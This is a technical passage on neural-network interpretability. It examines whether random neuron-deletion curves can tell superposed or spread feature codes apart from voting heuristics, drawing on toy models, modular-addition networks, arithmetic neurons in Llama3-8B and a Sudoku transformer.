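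Even the straight line of the exclusive rules is a mixture of votes. Take features that are each spread evenly over N neurons, and suppose that the inputs differ in how much signal they need: one N-th of them need at least one surviving neuron, one N-th need at least two, and so on up to N. The accuracy is

(1/N) × [P(at least 1 survives) + P(at least 2 survive) + … + P(all N survive)]

The probabilities in the brackets add up to the expected number of survivors, N(1 − p), so the accuracy is exactly 1 − p. A thoroughly spread code with varied margins can therefore have the same accuracy curve as a layer of dedicated neurons.

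For other shapes, the mixture can come as close as we like. Choose any continuous curve f(x) that rises from 0 with no survivors to 1 when all survive. Among n votes, give the k-out-of-n threshold the weight f(k/n) − f((k − 1)/n). These weights are never negative and add up to 1. The resulting accuracy is the Bernstein polynomial of f:

B_n f(x) = Σ_{k=0}^{n} f(k/n) C(n, k) x^k (1 − x)^(n−k)

*Bernstein approximation and beyond* (Cui and Pillichshammer, 2023) bases its proofs on the fact that the terms multiplying f(k/n) are binomial probabilities. B_n f(x) is therefore the average of f at the random fraction of votes that survive. With many votes, this fraction is almost always close to x, so the average is close to f(x). Bernstein's 1912 theorem, as stated in *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions* (2016), guarantees that the largest error over the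 whole curve shrinks to zero as n grows. According to the same paper, straight lines are the only functions B_n reproduces exactly, which is why the example of the exclusive rules needed no approximation.

*A Stone-Weierstrass approximation theorem for monotone functions* (Minguzzi, 2025) gives short proofs of two classical facts. If a curve f never falls, its Bernstein polynomial of degree n never falls either, and the polynomial differs from f by at most 5/4 of the largest change in f over any interval of length 1/√n.

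Suppose accuracy stays at 100% until 30% of the neurons are gone, then falls linearly to zero at 70%. A mixture of votes with 100 neurons, in which the thresholds from 31 to 70 each have a weight of 1/40, matches this curve to within about 4.6 percentage points, even though a researcher might reasonably suspect an error-correcting code. The largest errors are at the two corners. With 1,000 neurons, the largest error is about 1.4 points. The general bound is much looser, allowing an error of up to 31 points with 100 neurons.

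If a researcher can choose the thresholds of a heuristics model after seeing the degradation curve, a good fit is weak evidence for heuristics. The same is true of a superposition model with freely chosen feature strengths or margins. A fit would be stronger evidence if the researcher measured the number of units and their thresholds separately, because the predicted curve could then turn out wrong.

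The number of neurons limits how steeply a mixture's accuracy can fall. With 25 neurons and independent deletion, a mixture of votes can lose at most about 4 percentage points of accuracy at p = 0.5 for each further 1% of neurons deleted. A steeper fall at that point requires more than 25 participating neurons, which could be either voting heuristics or shares of a feature.

### An inference from smoothness

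Researchers have used smooth curves as evidence for a mechanism. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied image classifiers in which each module adds its output to a running sum, so information can bypass the module. A network with n modules contains 2^n paths from input to output, because a path can enter or skip each module. Deleting any single module from a 54-module network usually made no noticeable difference, but deleting any layer of VGG, an older design with no bypasses, reduced performance to chance.

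Veit and colleagues then deleted several modules at random and found that the error rose smoothly as they deleted more. They reasoned that an ensemble's performance depends smoothly on its number of members, and concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles. I think the comparison with VGG is good evidence that the modules don't depend heavily on one another. The smooth curve is much weaker evidence, because a spread code would also produce one.

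The paths also differ from independent heuristics because an experimenter can't delete them separately. Each deleted module removes half of the remaining paths, so ten deletions leave about one path in a thousand. Yet the error rate was only about 20%. Perhaps a few short paths supply most of the output, or perhaps all the class scores shrank together and the largest stayed ahead. The deletion curve is compatible with either explanation. Veit and colleagues have separate evidence about path length from a 110-layer network, where most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

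### The conditions for a match

A spread feature and a set of voting heuristics will always give the same curve if their contributions add up, both networks use the same readout, the units match in number and size, the experimenter deletes units at random, and no later part compensates for the loss in only one of the networks.

Additivity holds exactly within one MLP block, the part of a transformer that contains its neurons. Nikankin and colleagues write the block's output as a sum of fixed output vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activation. Additivity can fail between blocks. Some of the arithmetic rules they describe promote an answer directly, but others respond to only one of the two numbers and often write features for later processing. Deleting a neuron that implements one of these other rules changes the contributions of neurons in later blocks, but the formulas above assume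 that the remaining contributions stay the same.

The readout has to match because the same layer can give very different curves under a threshold and under a comparison of signals. In the five-vote example, the wrong answer's logit was fixed at 2.5. If that logit also came from rules in the same layer, deletion would weaken both answers, and the right one could stay ahead with fewer than three votes.

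Units with equal effective neuron counts can still have different detection curves. The earlier example of a feature with half of its signal on one neuron and 1% on each of fifty others has an N of about 3.9. A detector that needs more than half of the signal fails whenever the large neuron is missing and almost always works otherwise. Its curve is practically 1 − p, as for an exclusive rule, so it finds the feature 90% of the time at p = 0.1. A feature with four equal shares has nearly the same N, but its detector needs three of the four neurons and succeeds 95% of the time at the same p. The two features would still have almost identical squared-error curves.

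Marichal, Mathonet and Waldhauser (2010) show in *On signature-based expressions of system reliability* that the decomposition into votes holds for every system if and only if the states of the parts are exchangeable, meaning that the chance of a group of parts all surviving depends only on how many parts it contains. Deleting each neuron independently with the same probability satisfies this condition, and so does deleting a fixed number of neurons chosen at random, but deleting the neurons with the largest weights first does not.

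The order of deletion makes a considerable difference. Sager and colleagues compared two kinds of network that had learned the same algorithm for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), one of which used its neurons much more evenly than the other. When they deleted neurons at random, average accuracy up to p = 0.8 was 0.77 for the even network and 0.67 for the uneven one. When they deleted the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first, the accuracies were 0.58 and 0.33, so the gap grew from about 0.10 to 0.25.

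Compensation in a later layer can change a curve more than any of the differences above. For the feature spread over 25 neurons, a later layer might divide the readout by the surviving fraction 1 − p before the detector compares it with 0.5. At p = 0.5, the detector would then need only seven surviving neurons instead of thirteen, and its success rate would rise from 50% to 99.3%. A vote of 25 heuristics without that layer would still succeed 50% of the time. Adding the same layer after the heuristics would make the two curves coincide again.

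## Measurements that separate the two toy models

When a spread code and a set of independent heuristics give the same average curve, an experimenter can often still tell them apart using the unaveraged data. The two networks differ in which features fail together, how they respond to additional active features, and how often they produce false positives. These differences hold only if each heuristic has its own neurons, which may not be true of real heuristics.

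Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculations for the toy model with a linear hidden layer and features of length 1.

### Which features fail together

The earlier detector, which needs three of its five neurons, fails 16.3% of the time at p = 0.3. Average accuracy is therefore 83.7% whether two features use the same five neurons in equal shares or each has five of its own. If they share neurons, any deletion that disables one detector also disables the other, so both fail in 16.3% of trials. If they have separate neurons, both fail in only 2.7% of trials.

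In general, the retained signals R_i and R_j of two features depend on which neurons survive, and neurons that carry both features make the signals vary together:

covariance of R_i and R_j = p(1 − p) Σ_k W_ki² W_kj²

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = Σ_k W_ki² W_kj² / √(Σ_k W_ki⁴ × Σ_k W_kj⁴)

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the correlation between two features' signal losses is the same at every deletion rate. It is 1 in the evenly spread code, because all features lose the same fraction of their signal, and 0 for heuristics on disjoint units. In the pentagon, it ranges from 0.10 for features 1 and 2 to 1 for features 2 and 5.

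This formula squares the weights, so it ignores their signs and measures shared neurons instead of overlapping directions. For example, it gives a correlation of 1 for the two orthogonal features that Shi and colleagues rotate by 45 degrees, although the layer is not in superposition.

In a randomly oriented code, two features with overlap g have a correlation of about (1 + 2g²)/3, which is a third even when g is zero. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap among features of equal length. For 100 features in 20 neurons, the bound implies an average g² of at least 0.04. At that minimum, the average correlation is 0.36, of which about 0.33 comes from spreading and 0.03 from superposition.

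An average correlation can also hide superposition. If 20 neurons each hold one antipodal pair, every feature has a correlation of 1 with its partner and 0 with the other 38. The average is below 0.03, which a researcher could easily mistake for a sign of separate heuristics. The full table of pairwise correlations is therefore a better measurement than the average.

### Adding active features

Interference makes a feature's readout worse as more features become active, whereas a heuristic without cross-talk gives the same output regardless of the others. An experimenter can therefore distinguish the two models by holding one feature at full strength and switching on others.

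The next table shows the expected squared error in the tested feature's readout, before the bias and the ReLU. The code has 20 neurons and random weights of +1/√20 or −1/√20, and all active features are at full strength.

| Active features | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

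If each heuristic had 20 equal neurons of its own, the first row would apply however many heuristics were active.

Comparing only the increases from each row's starting value would misleadingly suggest that deletion does less harm when more features are active. Deleting 30% of the neurons raises the error by 0.10 with one active feature and by 0.04 with five, but the second increase is smaller only because deletion removes some of the interference that was there from the start.

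It also matters which features are present together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish alternating interference, where one feature is present and the network must detect that another is absent, from simultaneous interference, where both are present and the network must distinguish them from, say, one feature at double strength. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, exactly one is present in about 2% of inputs and both are present in only 0.01%. According to Gurnee and colleagues, toy models tolerate a lot of alternating interference but tend to avoid high simultaneous interference.

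A test that activates arbitrary combinations of features may measure performance on inputs that never occurred in training. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of 100 features that never occurred together. The effective weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Activating the tested feature with features from the other set could therefore produce a quite different curve from activating it with features it normally occurs with, so it seems best to run both versions and report them separately.

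With heuristics, the extra rules should also be irrelevant to the answer being tested. If they vote for that answer or its closest rival, performance will change even though no rule interferes with another.

### Signals from absent features

The correct output for an absent feature is zero. A heuristic with its own neurons meets this requirement at every p, because its neurons stay inactive when its condition is not met. In superposition, every active feature can push an absent feature's readout above zero.

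The earlier interference formulas also apply to an absent feature's readout, except that all of the *a* active features contribute, not just *a* − 1. In the random code, false signals are therefore present before any deletion and shrink as *p* rises, while in the orthogonal spread code they appear only after deletion. False signals in the intact network indicate that the original directions overlap, but those that appear only after deletion could come from spreading alone.

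This second inference needs some care in a trained network, because the output ReLU hides negative interference. In the pentagon, for instance, deleting neuron 2 makes features 2 and 5 falsely activate each other, even though their directions already overlapped before the deletion. Recording the readout both before and after the ReLU would reveal such cases.

A negative bias can also hide false activations, as Gorton and Lewis note, but only while the total interference is small enough. Suppose an absent feature overlaps with each of three active features by 0.1 and has a bias of −0.2. One or two active features produce no false output, but all three produce an output of 0.1. Deleting half the neurons reduces the average total from 0.3 to 0.15, which the bias removes. An experimenter who activates one feature at a time would find no false activations in the intact layer.

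### A simulation with 100 features and 20 neurons

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy models with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden neurons, with the fraction of inputs containing each feature ranging from 100% down to 10%. The same architecture suits a deletion experiment:

1. Train networks from several random seeds, some with each feature present in 10% of inputs and some with 2%. Olah and colleagues used the lower figure with the same layer sizes, which gives two active features on average. Train until the loss stops falling, because they found that interference in fully trained networks was more structured than in undertrained ones.
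2. Exclude features that the intact network does not represent.
3. For each p from 0.1 to 0.9, draw 1,000 deletion sets by deleting each neuron independently. Use the same sets for every feature, and leave the readout weights and biases unchanged.
4. For each feature and deletion set, calculate the retained signal, Σ_k z_k W_ki² / |W_i|².
5. Present each feature at full strength, alone and with one, four and nine randomly chosen companions. Record its readout, its output and the outputs of all absent features, averaged over many choices of companions.
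6. Store each measurement in a table with one row per feature and one column per deletion set, and keep a separate table for each p and each number of active features.
7. Plot the mean of each table against p, the standard deviation within each row, and the correlation between every pair of rows. Plot errors and false activations with a separate line for each number of active features.

The experiment also needs a comparison network with the same average curve and no shared neurons. Drawing a separate deletion set for each feature imitates such a network, a layer of 2,000 neurons in which every feature has 20 to itself, with its original weights. The retained signals then have exactly the same expected mean and scatter as before, but their correlations are zero apart from sampling noise, typically about 0.03 with 1,000 deletion sets. If each feature's output also depends only on its own block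 of neurons, the network has no interference or false activations.

The correlations depend on how the features are oriented relative to the neurons, so it is also worth repeating the procedure with random rotations of W. Otherwise, the effect of a chance orientation could look like a property of superposition.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeats the setup with 100 features and 20 neurons and counts a feature as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01. Such a feature could have a signal of only 0.0001, so this threshold seems too lenient for step 2. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) uses a stricter kind of test. It includes a network in its analysis of ablation damage only if the intact decoder does better than always guessing the median answer. The median of a sparse feature is zero, so the corresponding rule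 would keep only features that the network reconstructs better than a constant output of zero would.

Elimadi's published code also generates its data differently from the original toy model. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps that number only if it exceeds the sparsity S. At S = 0.9, active features therefore have strengths between 0.9 and 1, whereas those in the original model range from 0 to 1. This makes the average squared strength of active features 2.7 times as high as in the original model. For the same directions, the interference variance is also 2.7 times as high.

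The number of features per dimension is the sum of the squared lengths of all the directions, divided by the 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis's printed formula divides by n, which they define as the number of features. If the network represents all 100 features, the correct result is about 5, but the printed formula gives about 1, which would suggest no superposition.

### Reading the results

The measurements are more informative together than separately, because two codes can give the same result on one measurement and different results on another. The table gives the results expected from idealised codes.

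| Network | Correlation of damage | Effect of more active features | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics on separate neurons, no cross-talk | 0 | None | None |
| Orthogonal features, evenly spread | 1 | Error rises only after deletion | Appear after deletion |
| Random superposed code, evenly spread | 1 | Error rises even without deletion | Present from the start, then shrink |
| Antipodal pairs, one pair per neuron | 1 within a pair, 0 otherwise | Error only if the partner is active | None |

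A high correlation with no false activations in the intact layer would suggest spreading without much harmful overlap. Antipodal pairs are the hardest to recognise, because testing one feature at a time gives the same results as it would with dedicated neurons. They can be detected when both features in a pair are active, or when the experimenter looks at which features fail together.

Averaging over features before comparing deletion sets discards the correlations, but the average still varies more across deletion sets in one model than in the other. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average retained signal is about 0.11 if 100 features share 20 neurons fairly evenly, and about 0.02 in the comparison network. Averaging over deletion sets as well removes this last difference.

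The opposite mistake is to calculate one correlation from deletion sets with different values of p. Every feature loses more signal as p rises, so even features on separate neurons will appear to fail together. In the comparison network, pooling the sets from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 would give a correlation of about 0.7, although the correlation at each p is zero.

Deleting a fixed number of neurons also distorts the comparison. Much of the correlation in a spread code arises because deletion sets vary in size, and larger sets weaken all the features more. If every set contains exactly ten of the 20 neurons, the average correlation in a randomly oriented code falls from about 0.36 to nearly zero, and the result looks like separate heuristics. In a perfectly even code, the retained signals no longer vary, so the correlation is undefined.

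As *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* points out, damage measured with a fixed decoder shows how much that decoder relied on what the experimenter removed. Refitting the readout for each deletion set would instead show whether a newly trained decoder could recover the information, which this simulation is not meant to measure.

### Deleting directions instead of neurons

Features can share neurons without sharing directions, so it helps to follow neuron deletion with an experiment that removes a direction. Suppose the experimenter removes the hidden layer's component along W_i. Feature i loses all of its signal, and another feature j loses a fraction g², where g is the overlap between them. Orthogonal features lose nothing, even if they use the same neurons. With 100 features of length 1 in 20 neurons, the other features lose an average of at least 4% each, and no rotation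 can reduce this average.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) report a related experiment on trained networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step, on 11 cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They then looked for two parts of the network where removing one impaired only the first task and removing the other impaired only the second, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation.

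In networks with the tanh activation function, deleting neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Searching for a better way to assign neurons to tasks raised it only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues learned a rotation and deleted groups of rotated coordinates, the score rose to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. In networks with the softplus activation function, deleting neurons already gave 0.59.

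The two tasks in the tanh networks therefore relied on overlapping neurons but could be disrupted separately. A researcher who only deleted neurons would probably have concluded that the tasks shared a mechanism. Saha and colleagues stress that this kind of separability differs from superposition, and their method separates two whole tasks without identifying the features in either.

### When heuristics share neurons

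The main objection to these measurements is that heuristics can themselves be in superposition. A heuristic may be as simple as "if A and B are present, favour C", and it doesn't need its own neuron. Hänni and colleagues construct layers of such rules to detect pairs of features. One layer can hold many more rules than it has neurons, so the rules share neurons and interfere with one another.

The forum post *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a more general construction that places many small networks, or circuits, inside one larger network. It copies each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the larger network, and any two neurons from different circuits share at most one of these. If z circuits of width d are active in a network of width D, the overlap between circuits causes an expected squared error proportional to (z − 1)d/D in an active circuit and zd/D in an inactive one. For circuits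 one neuron wide, these expressions have the same form as those for a random code of features, (a − 1)/m and a/m.

All of the signs of superposition can therefore return: damage is correlated across rules that share a neuron, error increases as more rules are active, and rules activate when their conditions are not met. According to the post, the leading source of error is signals that leak into inactive circuits, because they return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. The largest errors therefore first appear in the second layer, so a simulation with a single hidden layer can't reproduce them.

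The correlation between such rules may also be too weak to notice. Two rules with six equal shares each and one neuron in common have a correlation of 1/6. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, about 3.6% of pairs would have a neuron in common, and the average correlation over all pairs would be 0.006. A researcher could easily conclude that the rules were on separate neurons. One of the post's authors expects that almost any scheme for computing in superposition over several layers will restrict each circuit to a small subset of neurons. If so, we should expect a low average correlation in networks that compute this way. *Rotations in Superposition* also limits any two circuits to one shared neuron, because its error calculations depend on this limit.

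In the toy model, the two descriptions can coincide exactly. When feature j is active at full strength, neuron k contributes W_ki W_kj to the readout of feature i. If we call this contribution a vote by neuron k for output i, the superposed network becomes a set of voting rules that share neurons. Both descriptions then predict the same value in every cell of every table. The earlier equivalence between average curves therefore extends to every individual measurement, and testing more deletion sets would not separate the two descriptions.

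A positive result therefore shows that features share neurons, but not that the network lacks heuristics. A negative result applies only to the rules the experimenter tested, and the network may contain other rules that do overlap.

Heuristics in real language models may well share neurons. When Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons in Llama3-8B by the arithmetic rules they implemented, they allowed one neuron to count under several rules. They also selected the 3,200 most important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operations. On average, 54% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of two operations' sets appeared in both, or about 2,200 neurons. This overlap makes it doubtful that different rules use separate neurons, but it does not prove that they share them, because some of the shared neurons may implement a single rule that is useful for both operations.

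A small extension of the simulation would provide a known example of rules that share units. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) keeps the toy model's architecture and input data but trains it to output linear combinations of the input features, Ax, with the entries of A drawn at random between 0 and 3. Each input feature then has its own rule for contributing to the outputs, and the task is designed to make these rules share parameters. Running the deletion procedure on this model would show how strongly known rules can produce each sign when they overlap. The effect of having more features active would need careful interpretation, because several rules contribute to the same correct output.

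## Deletion experiments on trained networks

The derivation predicts that a network tolerates random deletion better when it spreads each feature over more neurons, and that the signal lost by deleting several neurons equals the sum of the losses from deleting each one alone. Experiments on trained networks support the direction of the first effect but not its predicted size, and they contradict the second prediction where later units respond to the damage. The order in which experimenters delete neurons and what they replace them with can each change a degradation curve as much as how the network encodes its features.

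### One algorithm on more or fewer neurons

Sager and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add numbers modulo 31, each with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. Ordinary training with Adam, a standard optimizer, produced a concentrated network, in which about 84 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. To get a more even network, the researchers rescaled the gradients of the incoming weights so that every neuron got a learning signal of the same size. Both networks represent each number as an angle at several frequencies and add the angles. By a count based on outgoing weights, the concentrated network uses about 154 neurons and the even one about 254.

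The researchers then deleted neurons from the first hidden layer by setting their outgoing weights to zero, without retraining. For random deletion, they drew 20 sets of neurons at each fraction from 0 to 0.8, in steps of 0.1.

| Order of deletion | What the figure measures | Concentrated | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Average accuracy from p = 0 to 0.8 | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Average accuracy from p = 0 to 0.8 | 0.332 | 0.581 |
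| Most harmful neuron first | Neurons deleted before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | Fraction deleted with accuracy still at 90% or more | 62% | 20% |
| Least harmful neuron first | Neurons deleted with accuracy still at 90% or more | 191 | 160 |

The even network tolerates random deletion better, although it starts from a lower accuracy (97.6% against 99.8%). Dividing each average by the starting accuracy gives 0.79 for the even network and 0.68 for the other, which widens the gap slightly. Both values are above the 0.60 that a straight-line decline would give.

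The additive formula predicts a smaller gap. With half of the neurons deleted, the standard deviation of the surviving score, calculated from Sager and colleagues' proposition, is 8.1% of its mean for 154 equal contributions and 6.3% for 254. Both figures are low enough that the score would rarely be far from its mean.

Counts based on outgoing weights alone probably overstate how many neurons matter. When the researchers multiplied each neuron's outgoing weights by its average activation, the counts came to about 88 and 208, which would make the standard deviations 10.7% and 6.9%. These counts are still averages over inputs, so fewer neurons may support the answer to any particular sum. The proposition also excludes neurons that lower the correct score and ignores the 30 competing scores that the network compares with the correct one.

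A second experiment shows the mismatch more clearly. Sager and colleagues fixed the relative sizes of the outgoing weights during training, without rescaling the gradients. They set the effective count to 60%, 80% or 99% of the layer, and the average accuracies under random deletion were 0.647, 0.675 and 0.777. The last figure matches that of networks trained with rescaled gradients in that experiment, so tolerance seems to depend on how the weights are distributed, not on how training produced that distribution. But the additive formula predicts diminishing returns, with the calculated standard deviation falling from 8.1% to 7.0% between the 60% and 80% networks, and only to 6.3% at 99%. Measured accuracy rose by 0.028 in the first step and 0.102 in the second.

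Accuracy also depends on more than the count. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input, had a count of about 207 and an average accuracy of 0.805, at least as high as that of the even networks with a count of 254.

### A count for the layer is not a count for a feature

The formula for the layer count differs from the one for N. If a_j is the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights,

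layer count = (Σ_j a_j)² / Σ_j a_j²

N has a similar form to the layer formula, but it uses a feature's shares of signal, which are squared weights in the toy model. For a feature with weights of 2, 1 and 1 on three neurons, the layer formula gives 2.7 and N is 2.

More importantly, a neuron's outgoing weights combine everything the neuron does. A layer of 256 dedicated neurons with equally large outgoing weights has a layer count of 256, yet every feature in it has an N of 1. A high layer count therefore can't show that any one feature is spread across many neurons. Knowing the algorithm helps, because if it uses only a few frequencies but most of the layer, many neurons must contribute to each frequency.

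The study does not measure superposition, and the task gives little reason to expect it, because the first hidden layer has about four neurons for each of its 62 inputs (31 for each number). The even network's neurons were also more specialised. On average, the strongest frequency accounted for 88% of the power in a neuron's input weights, compared with 67% in the concentrated network. Tolerance therefore rose with selectivity, which fits redundancy among neurons that do the same job, but not the idea that networks survive deletion because each neuron does many jobs.

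The strongest sign of a plateau comes from a transformer with 4,096 MLP neurons that Sager and colleagues trained on the same task. Rescaling the gradients raised its average accuracy under largest-first deletion from 0.580 to 0.941, and its accuracy before deletion was 100% with or without rescaling. If accuracy never rose as neurons were deleted, the 0.941 average implies that it was still at least 88% with 40% of them gone. A well-spread code read by comparing logits would behave like this. But a transformer can also carry information around its MLP, so the plateau may not be entirely due to the MLP's code.

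### Why pruning reverses the result

The concentrated network does worse when important neurons go first and better when unimportant ones do. The additive model explains this without any difference in algorithm. As an idealisation, suppose that 172 neurons carry equal shares of the signal and the other 84 carry nothing. These calculations give the signal left in such a layer:

| Fraction deleted, p | Random order (average) | Largest first | Smallest first |
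|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |

If all 256 neurons contributed equal shares, the layer would retain exactly 1 − p after losing a fraction p of them, whatever the order of deletion. Depending on that order, the uneven layer produces a straight line, a steeper line that reaches zero early, or a plateau followed by a decline. A plateau in a pruning experiment may therefore mean only that the experimenter deleted idle neurons first.

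The same model fails for the even network. Its outgoing weights vary by only about 9% around their mean, so the order of deletion should hardly matter. If the signal were proportional to outgoing weights, deleting the half of the neurons with the largest outgoing weights would leave a calculated 0.46 of the signal, compared with 0.50 for random deletion. But switching from random to largest-first deletion cut average accuracy from 0.770 to 0.581.

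Neurons with similar outgoing weights might serve the same frequency. Ranked deletion would then remove whole frequencies, whereas random deletion would remove some neurons from each. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why small differences in weight had such a large effect. It would also mean that an even layer count can hide groups of neurons whose combined loss would badly damage the network.

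The amount of unevenness depends partly on the optimizer. In a 30-million-parameter language model, 24% of the MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and a common form of weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights. Adjusting the decay for each neuron reduced that share to 1.3% and raised the random-deletion average from 0.42 to 0.49. Two models with the same architecture and training data could therefore have different deletion curves because of a setting unrelated to the features they represent.

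### Knocking out arithmetic rules

A researcher who knows what individual neurons do can choose which ones to delete more precisely than by the size of their weights. Nikankin and colleagues did this in Llama3-8B, where they had matched 91% of the most important arithmetic neurons to at least one simple rule. In their first knockout experiment, they removed one type of rule at a time by setting the activations of all its neurons to zero. They then compared 100 prompts that satisfied the rule with 100 that did not.

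Accuracy on the prompts that satisfied the rule fell by an average of "29% out of 95%". This most likely means a drop of 29 percentage points, to 66%, though a drop of 29% of the original accuracy would leave about the same, 67%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the prompts that did not satisfy them.

This roughly matches the voting model, in which a prompt fails when the deleted rules contributed more to the right answer than that answer's lead over its strongest rival. Assuming the deletion changed nothing else in the network, about three in ten of these prompts had a lead that depended on a single type of rule. Nikankin and colleagues say the others survived because several types of rule support each prompt and because some neurons don't respond to every prompt their rule should cover.

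In the second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons separately for each prompt. They identified the rules the prompt satisfied and deleted the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons that matched rules the prompt didn't satisfy. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The result was the same at every training checkpoint they examined, from 23,000 to 143,000 steps.

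Twenty-five neurons would be about 0.2% of a layer in Llama3-8B (this report's calculation). The arithmetic circuit in that model still worked when researchers kept only 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5%, and replaced the rest with their mean activations. A curve for arithmetic could therefore stay nearly flat until almost every neuron was gone, or collapse almost immediately, depending on which neurons were deleted first. The comparison isn't exact, because the two figures come from different models. The Llama3-8B experiment also deleted a different set of neurons for each prompt, so its results don't describe any single damaged network.

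Counting the matching rules would not be enough to predict either curve. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. Because rules contribute unequally, the binomial curve, which assumes equal contributions, would have to be replaced by one based on measured contributions.

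These experiments are good evidence that particular neurons support particular answers, but weaker evidence about whether the rules are independent. Because types share neurons, deleting one type also removes part of others, which may explain some of the damage to prompts that the rule doesn't cover.

### A Sudoku model that fails one cell at a time

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes a network that has a coherent internal model of its task but fails locally. One might expect such a network to fail gradually, and a collection of rules to fail locally. The network, an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step records of a Sudoku solver, completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly.

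The network's middle layers represent which digits each row, column and three-by-three box already contains. Simple classifiers could read all 243 of these yes-or-no facts (27 regions times nine digits) from the activations. They could also read whether each digit was still possible in each cell, which is 729 facts in a 576-dimensional space.

The directions for cells in the same row, column or box overlapped in a regular way, as they would if the network built them from the 243 facts about regions. The layer might look like a case of superposition, but whether it holds more features than dimensions depends on which of the two lists one takes as its features.

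The final MLP layer contains a much simpler code. Of its 3,456 neurons, 91 respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron and ten have two. To test these neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 positions in which two cells each had one possible digit. They took the cell the network was about to fill and replaced its neurons' activations with their means. The logit of the correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's digit rose by 0.66.

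The damage was therefore severe for one cell and almost absent for another on the same board. Just before the final MLP, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine options for its cell in 98.8% of cases, so deleting the neuron did not remove the information about which digit was correct. The neuron raises the logits of all nine digits by about the same amount, which makes the network fill that cell next. Without the neuron, the network will probably fill the other cell first, which is also a legal move. The experiment measured single predictions, so it does not show how often a damaged network would still complete the puzzle.

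Ablating attention heads in the middle layers caused the same kind of local damage. Kniazev and Fijalkow took three heads, one at a time, and replaced each head's output with its mean. Each replacement raised the logits of illegal digits by 0.94 to 1.69 in the region the head specialised in, and slightly lowered them in a comparable region.

Random deletion could still give a smooth average curve. If either neuron is enough for the ten cells with two, the expected share of cells with a working detector is

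[71(1 − p) + 10(1 − p²)] / 81

This average is 73% at p = 0.3 and 53% at p = 0.5 (calculations), so it nearly matches the straight line for dedicated neurons. A researcher who looked only at the average would see no sign of the detailed world model in the earlier layers.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual values

Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced activations with their means, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' first knockout set them to zero. The two methods would probably give similar results for the Sudoku neurons. The Sudoku study's counts imply that an average cell has exactly one possible digit in about 2.7% of positions, so a neuron active only in those positions has a mean close to zero, about 3% of its usual value when active (calculations).

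In the toy model, replacing neurons with their means has nearly the same effect as deleting them for rare features, but not for common ones. If a feature's average strength over all inputs is x̄, mean replacement restores a fraction x̄ of the signal that deletion removes from a full-strength feature, ignoring interference. For a feature present in 1% of inputs with an average strength of one half when present, x̄ is 0.005 and the difference is negligible. If the feature is always present, x̄ is 0.5, so mean replacement halves the signal error and reduces its square to a quarter.

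Counterfactual replacement changes the curve more than zeroing does, because the replaced neurons now encode a different input. In the earlier random code, a readout picks the strongest of ten candidate features, and it picks correctly 93% of the time when half of the neurons are set to zero. If those neurons instead take their activations from an input with a different candidate present, half of the neurons encode the right candidate and half encode the wrong one, so the readout is right at most half of the time. At higher p, it will mostly pick the other input's candidate.

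Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacement values on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements that differ in a single detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. Let a neuron's activation be a on one statement and a′ on its partner. If the experimenter replaces a with some value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the activation that belongs to the partner.

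For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The formula then gives these doses:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | 4 |
| Mean of the pair (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |

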